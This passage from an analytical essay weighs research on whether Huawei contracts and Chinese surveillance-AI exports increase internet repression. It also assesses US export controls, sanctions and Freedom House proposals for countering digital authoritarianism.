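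Their outcome measures come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), which asks experts to rate countries. Four of its ratings cover how often a government blocks political websites, how often it shuts down the internet, how thoroughly it monitors political content on social media, and how likely it is to arrest people for what they post. The table gives the estimated effects of contracts worth at least $1 million. For scale, the average autocracy scores 0.94 on internet filtering and the average democracy −1.28, a gap of 2.22 points.

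| Outcome | Effect in autocracies | Effect in democracies | Effect in autocracies after ten years, as a share of the gap between autocracies and democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | +0.40 | +0.08 | Nearly 25% |
| Internet shutdowns | +0.43 | −0.13 | About 35% |
| Social media monitoring | +0.40 | +0.20 | Nearly 20% |
| Arrests for online content | +0.21 | −0.18 | About 11% |

All four increases in autocracies are statistically significant, but none of the changes in democracies are. Larger contracts tend to have larger effects in autocracies. For filtering, the estimate rises from 0.28 for contracts of at least $250,000 to 0.48 for those of at least $10 million. These effects are substantial but far too small to turn an average democracy into an average autocracy.

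For social media monitoring, the estimated effects in democracies are between half and three-quarters the size of those in autocracies, depending on contract size. They are too imprecise to distinguish reliably from either zero or the estimates for autocracies, so they do not establish that there is no effect in democracies. The difference between democracies and autocracies is much clearer for shutdowns.

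Carter and Carter also find that a strong civil society, the rule of law and free media seem to protect democracies. In Costa Rica, one of Huawei's largest customers, prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020 over a unit that had compiled confidential personal data, and the president disbanded the unit. Where such protections are weak, democracies with Huawei contracts are more likely to shut down the internet and monitor social media. CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a Stanford summary of the research, cites India as an important example of a democracy that shuts down the internet.

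### How far to trust the result

V-Dem's experts may simply assume that repression has increased when they see Chinese companies arrive in a country. Carter and Carter tested this with Chinese aid and arms sales, which should prompt the same assumption, and found no similar effect on the ratings. They got much the same results with Freedom House's own internet freedom scores, although those are also expert judgements.

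Although the data span many countries, they cover only one company and end in 2017, before most of the safe city deals that made the news. Carter and Carter know each contract's value but seldom what it covered, so an effect could come from cameras, filtering equipment or the engineers who came with the equipment.

Some very large deals also seem to be missing or undervalued. Gagliardone reports that ZTE and Huawei shared a $1.6 billion expansion of Ethiopia's network, which equals the value of all the deals in the dataset combined. Yet in the data Ethiopia ranks below Cameroon, whose total is only about $100 million. Carter and Carter argue that missing contracts make their estimates too low, because some countries in the comparison group were actually customers. That is probably right on average, but it may not hold if the missing deals differ from the recorded ones.

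The more serious problem is timing. Suppose a president decides to crack down, buys Huawei equipment and starts arresting bloggers, all within a couple of years. The president's earlier record would not show that decision, so the method would attribute to the contract repression that would have happened anyway. Controlling for protests and coups helps, but neither measures a government's intentions.

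### Whether autocracies buy more

Research on a narrower technology suggests that this worry is realistic. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected data on 1,636 deals for facial recognition and related surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals compared with 215 for the United States. After allowing for trade in other advanced technologies, they found that China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, but they found no such pattern in American exports.

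This seems to contradict Carter and Carter's finding that regime type does not predict who buys, but the two teams measured different things. Carter and Carter looked at one company's contracts, most of them for telecommunications, which every government needs. Beraja and colleagues looked at surveillance products from many companies, and grouped weak democracies with autocracies. They also asked whether these countries bought more surveillance AI than their other technology imports would predict. In total, mature democracies bought more, averaging 18 surveillance AI deals each from all suppliers, compared with between eight and nine for the other group. It's quite possible that autocracies have a particular preference for Chinese facial recognition but not for Huawei base stations.

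Beraja and colleagues also found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of greater unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a large increase, the chance of a deal that year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher. They found no sign of extra buying before the unrest, nor did they find this pattern in imports from the United States or among mature democracies. This favours the demand explanation, since unrest abroad gives a threatened government a direct reason to buy but gives Beijing only an indirect reason to sell. Chinese aid also did not predict these purchases, though it did predict Huawei contracts.

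Countries that bought the technology during unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. Beraja and colleagues write that the imports and the decline "may be joint outcomes" of a government's move towards greater control, and they do not claim that the technology caused the decline. The same possibility makes the Huawei results hard to interpret. They found a similar, less certain decline among autocracies and weak democracies that bought American surveillance AI during unrest. They also found that 1 of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 light importers, but different outcomes in a few countries would erase that gap.

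### Unused tools and other suppliers

A purchase can only increase repression if the buyer can use it. Carter and Carter report that Steven Feldstein, whose count of AI surveillance exports underlies much of this research, documented several governments that struggled to use the tools of digital repression they had imported. Gagliardone describes the rollout of safe city projects as chaotic. He notes that crime in Islamabad fell in 2016 after Huawei installed its system but had risen by 33 percent by the end of 2018. Crime figures are a poor guide to political uses, however, because a system that does little about robbery may still help the police follow an opposition leader.

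Company staff can make up for a government's lack of technical skill. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei engineers had helped Ugandan police in 2018 to read the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a musician and opposition politician, and track his location. It also reported that Huawei staff had helped Zambia's security forces track government critics. Huawei denied the allegations. If the allegations are accurate, they are the most direct evidence that a Chinese company made particular acts of repression possible, though they do not show that Beijing ordered the help.

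Governments can also buy surveillance technology from outside China. According to Weiss, Feldstein found that Saudi Arabia bought from Google, Amazon, Britain's BAE and Japan's NEC as well as Huawei. Private camera networks in South Africa rely on facial recognition and crime prediction from Australia and Israel. Ethiopia, the largest recipient of Chinese telecoms loans in Africa, got its first training in tapping online communications from the US National Security Agency, which began work there in 2002. Ethiopia later bought spyware called FinSpy from a firm based first in Britain and then in Germany, and hired Hacking Team, an Italian company, to intercept the communications of journalists and opposition leaders abroad.

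Gagliardone also uses Ethiopia to argue that Chinese money had not made governments more repressive, because the country opened up its media after Abiy Ahmed became prime minister in 2018. This argument has the same weakness as Shahbaz's about Vietnam, though it reaches the opposite conclusion. Later events also weakened it, since the authorities cut off phone and internet service in Tigray when war broke out there in November 2020.

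Carter and Carter suggest that the effect they found is unique to Huawei, because general growth in internet and telephone access had no similar effect. But access figures measure how many people are connected, not who sold the government its surveillance tools. Testing whether the effect is unique to Huawei would require comparing its customers with governments that bought similar systems from American, European or Israeli companies.

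## What Shahbaz proposes that democracies do

In 2018 Shahbaz wanted democracies to restrict the trade in surveillance technology, but he thought it more important that they show they could manage the internet better than China does. By 2024 his requests to the US Congress were about data flows, diplomacy and funding, and a colleague, not Shahbaz, asked for more trade restrictions.

### Restricting trade

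Shahbaz recommended tighter import and export controls, and financial sanctions on technology companies involved in human rights abuses. An import ban on Chinese equipment may protect the networks of the country that imposes it and cost the supplier some revenue, but other governments can keep buying it.

Shahbaz proposed using the Global Magnitsky Act to sanction companies that "knowingly" provide surveillance systems for crackdowns like the one in Xinjiang. This US law lets the government freeze the American assets of foreigners involved in serious human rights abuses, and Americans generally can't do business with anyone sanctioned under it. It could be hard to prove that a company acted knowingly if it sells the same cameras to police forces and shopping centres.

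He also asked Congress to revive the Global Online Freedom Act, which its supporters had introduced in every Congress from 2006 to 2014 without success. Freedom House had backed an earlier version, as had Yahoo, according to the CSCE, a US government commission that monitors human rights. The 2013 bill saw no major action after its first three weeks, by the dates in ProPublica's *H.R.491*. Its text, which GovInfo publishes, has three main parts:

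- **Listing countries.** Each year the secretary of state would name the countries whose governments were responsible for "a systematic pattern of substantial restrictions on Internet freedom".
- **Barring exports.** The Commerce Department would list products whose main purpose is to help a foreign government censor or monitor communications, or that a seller has specially configured for this. Nobody could export them from the United States to the government of a named country, or to a telecoms company it even partly owned. The president could waive the ban case by case.
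- **Company disclosure.** Internet companies that file annual reports with the US securities regulator would have to explain how they handle demands for user data from the named governments, and how they tell users about content removed at a government's request. Members in good standing of the Global Network Initiative, an industry and human rights body, would be exempt.

The act would do little about Chinese exports. Its disclosure rules might cover Chinese internet companies listed in New York, but Huawei is privately held and Hikvision's shares trade in Shenzhen. The export ban is mainly a way to stop American companies from equipping censors, and its "main purpose" test would probably still allow exports of ordinary network equipment that a government could also use for filtering.

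### What an American export rule can reach

The main tool the United States has used is the Entity List, a trade blacklist that the Commerce Department maintains. Anyone who wants to send goods, software or technology covered by US export rules to a listed company needs a licence. This applies wherever the transaction takes place, as JD Supra explains, so a distributor in Singapore needs a licence too.

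Suppose a listed Chinese company makes cameras in Hangzhou and sells them to an African police force. How much the United States can do depends on what is inside the camera:

1. If all the parts and software are Chinese, US export rules don't apply. American diplomats can only try to talk the buyer out of it.
2. If the camera needs an American chip, the chip's supplier must apply for a licence to ship it to Hangzhou, and will probably be refused. The camera maker loses the police contract only if it has no stockpile and can't find another chip.
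3. Once the company has built the camera, its place on the list does not create a licence requirement for the sale to the police. The requirement applies when a listed company is the buyer, recipient or user of the goods, and here it is the seller. Some other US control would have to cover the camera or the police force.

Magnitsky sanctions could affect the sale more directly. American suppliers and banks would have to stop dealing with the camera maker, and the police force might struggle to pay the company in dollars.

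Controls on advanced chips going to China are a separate policy, meant to limit what Chinese companies and the Chinese state can build, regardless of how they use it. Only Beijing can require a licence for everything that Chinese companies sell abroad, and it has little reason to do so because it subsidises those sales.

### What the United States has done

In August 2018, two months before Shahbaz's essay appeared, the US government banned federal agencies and their contractors from using certain products from Huawei, ZTE and several other Chinese companies. Australia barred Huawei and ZTE from supplying its 5G networks.

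American import rules have become much stricter since. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, banned new models of Chinese telecoms and video surveillance equipment. In June 2026 it said it would extend the ban (AsiaOne, *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods*, 2026) to older Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision products (Mullick, *US expands ban on Chinese telecom equipment imports*, 2026).

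Another rule, in force since October 13, 2026, bars devices that contain smart components from companies the FCC considers a security threat. The first two devices blocked were a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter with chips from a Huawei subsidiary, according to Smalley (2026), in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*. These rules protect people in the United States but do not prevent Huawei from selling the same equipment in Uganda.

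The Entity List came closer to what Shahbaz had asked for. In *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security named Hikvision, Yitu, Dahua, SenseTime and four other companies, along with 20 police bodies in Xinjiang. It added CloudWalk in 2020. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought the 2019 listings were the first to punish companies for human rights abuses that did not otherwise involve goods under US export rules. The bureau listed the companies for their role in Xinjiang and did not mention their sales to other governments.

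In July 2024 the bureau also proposed export controls on facial recognition systems for "mass surveillance and crowd scanning", according to Tech Policy Press' *US Commerce Department Steps Up to Protect Human Rights*. Biometric Update's *Human rights groups want tighter US export controls for facial recognition* reports that Freedom House was one of ten groups that supported the plan. Because the rule would apply to American technology, it would restrict American sellers more than Chinese ones.

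The government has made less use of financial sanctions. Peterson and Hoffman (2022) wrote in *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption* that no surveillance company had faced stringent Magnitsky sanctions by June 2022, although officials were considering them for Hikvision. Peterson and Hoffman expected such sanctions to seriously damage Hikvision's ability to operate globally. The Treasury later sanctioned people and companies behind Intellexa, a spyware consortium.

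### Whether foreign sales fell

Hikvision offers a rough test because it has been on the Entity List since 2019 and publishes its foreign revenue. That revenue rose 68 percent, from 16.24 billion yuan in 2019 (Hikvision, 2020) to 27.22 billion in 2025 (Hikvision, 2026), and grew slightly as a share of total revenue, from 28 to 29 percent. The company reported especially strong growth in emerging markets.

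Blacklisting may still have cost Hikvision some business. Its foreign revenue still grew by about 9 percent a year on average after 2019, but that was slower than the 14 percent growth in 2019. The pandemic and other market changes could also explain the slowdown. The figures include sales to shops and offices as well as to police forces, so they don't show what happened to government surveillance contracts. In its report for 2024, Hikvision (2025) complained of "severe repression in some foreign countries" and promised to increase the foreign share of its revenue.

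Peterson and Hoffman suggest some reasons the controls may have had little effect. Chinese surveillance companies relied heavily on American chips and storage, but their supply chains were so opaque that outsiders couldn't tell whether the listed firms had found substitutes. SenseTime wrote most of its own software, so it was less exposed. Thousands of smaller Chinese surveillance companies were not on the list.

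The advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs (2026) also says that export controls have failed to deal with digital services and "intangible technology transfers". A customs officer can stop a shipment of chips, but expertise gained through a research partnership is much harder to control.

Freedom House still favours blacklisting. In September 2024, the month of Shahbaz's testimony, his colleague Yaqiu Wang asked Congress to consider putting more Chinese companies on the Entity List (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Wang gave the example of companies that "knowingly provide surveillance systems used for repressive crackdowns", repeating Shahbaz's wording from 2018.

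### A better model

Shahbaz did not think restrictions would be enough. In 2018 he wrote that the "best way" to stem digital authoritarianism was to prove that there is a better model for managing the internet. He wanted democracies to deal with online manipulation and the misuse of data without violating rights, and to put far more diplomatic effort into countering China's. He feared that governments looking for rules to copy would follow China, and a better model would give them a good democratic example to follow instead.

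Data protection law was his most developed example. He wanted people to be able to see, delete and move their data, and he wanted governments to have access to it only in limited circumstances, with a judge's approval and for a set time. He noted that laws proposed or passed in Argentina, Brazil and Indonesia closely resembled the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). He also praised Estonia, where citizens receive a notice when a government agency opens their files, except during an ongoing investigation.

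These examples make the idea credible, but they don't show that it would restrain a security service. Shahbaz pointed out that the GDPR does not apply to national security and defence. A government could copy the GDPR in full and still connect its cameras to a police watchlist.

He also asked civil society groups to monitor their own governments' dealings with China, including investments, official trainings, technology sales and transfers of user data. This addresses a real problem, since Zimbabweans had to learn about the CloudWalk deal from Chinese media. Publicity can also change the terms of a deal. Greitens recounts that after people in Malta objected to facial recognition in a Huawei project, the project's director said that the data would stay in Malta and that Huawei would have no direct access to it. That reduces the risk of Chinese spying but does not prevent misuse by the Maltese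 authorities.

### The requests of 2024

In his testimony to the House trade subcommittee, Shahbaz asked Congress to do five things:

1. Press the administration to have the US trade representative protect the free flow of data across borders.
2. Ensure strong American participation in multilateral institutions.
3. Take a country's human rights record, including internet freedom, into account in trade policy.
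4. Keep funding internet freedom, including local civil society groups and tools for getting around censorship.
5. Pass laws that make technology companies more transparent about content moderation, algorithms, data use and advertising, and give vetted researchers access to platform data.

Shahbaz's request about data flows is meant to counter data localization. It would not affect a police camera system, which keeps its data in the country anyway. Platform transparency has even less to do with Chinese exports, but it is part of his argument that democracies need a better model of their own.

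Since then the United States has moved in the opposite direction on participation and funding. In March 2025 Freedom House lost its State Department grant. That same month, the US Agency for Global Media tried to cancel its grant to the Open Technology Fund, which pays for anti-censorship tools, but reversed the decision after the fund sued. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the Freedom Online Coalition, through which governments coordinate their support for internet freedom.

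American absence from technical bodies is an older problem. Greitens cites a 2019 *Financial Times* report that since 2016 only Chinese companies had submitted surveillance standards to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, which had approved half of them. These standards can influence policy, because some recommend uses of facial recognition, such as by police in public places. Peterson and Hoffman say one obstacle to taking part is the cost, which can reach $300,000 a year per engineer for a company, and they want democracies to subsidise it.

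Freedom House has tried to make existing US sanctions easier to use. On March 20, 2025, it launched a form that lets groups anywhere report harmful technology to the Commerce, State and Treasury departments. Freedom House's *Template for Submissions to US Government* (2025) asks for the product, the supplier, the officials who used it and evidence tying it to a serious abuse, such as torture or mass arbitrary detention. It argues that US controls can have a global effect because many foreign companies build their tools with American components.

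The form gives local monitoring a practical use, and it could help officials prove that a company knew about abuses. But Freedom House says it cannot guarantee that the government will act. The form also requires a documented victim, so it is better suited to punishing past abuse than to stopping a contract before the cameras are installed.

### Cheaper suppliers, Western sellers and local safeguards

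A ban does not give buyers an alternative. By Greitens's figures, China's Export-Import Bank agreed to lend about 94 percent of the cost of the Philippines' 12,000-camera project. Greitens found that countries with high crime rates were more likely to adopt Chinese systems, and that mayors and governors often make the decision. A mayor who has promised to reduce crime before the next election may care more about how quickly a system starts working than about warnings from Washington.

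Shahbaz argues that democracies must offer an alternative and devote more "diplomatic and other resources" to it, but none of his recommendations would finance cheaper equipment. That is a serious gap for phone networks, which every country needs. But a subsidised Western facial recognition system might reduce the risk of Chinese spying while leaving the local police just as able to track protesters.

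Democracies also sell and use similar tools. Peterson and Hoffman cite the French company Amesys, whose technology Libyan agents under Muammar Gaddafi used to spy on journalists. According to Quartz (2026), nobody can tell which country received which European technology, because EU guidelines have member states report the types of technology they export separately from the destinations. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch wrote that much of the world sees the contest between American and Chinese technology as "evil versus evil". She supported Magnitsky sanctions but wanted the United States to reform its own surveillance first.

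Shahbaz largely accepts this criticism, since he complains about American surveillance himself. The Global Online Freedom Act would restrict American sellers, so it addresses this problem better than the Chinese one.

If harm depends mainly on the buyer's institutions, as Carter and Carter's results for democracies suggest, legal safeguards may do more good than limits on supply. In 2017 Huawei gave the French city of Valenciennes 240 cameras that can recognize faces, but French law bans real-time facial recognition, so the city does not use all the cameras' features. Greitens therefore proposes using American aid to help weak democracies write their own safeguards. Shahbaz's proposals on data protection and civil society have much the same purpose, though he doesn't rank them above sanctions.

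Safeguards last only as long as the government respects them. Cameras were already in place in Naypyidaw when Myanmar's army took power in 2021 and removed the protections against warrantless surveillance. An established autocracy is unlikely to accept such limits at all, so outsiders can do little there except restrict supply. Legal help is more likely to work in weak democracies that still have working courts and a free press, where the local groups that Shahbaz wanted Congress to fund can also operate.
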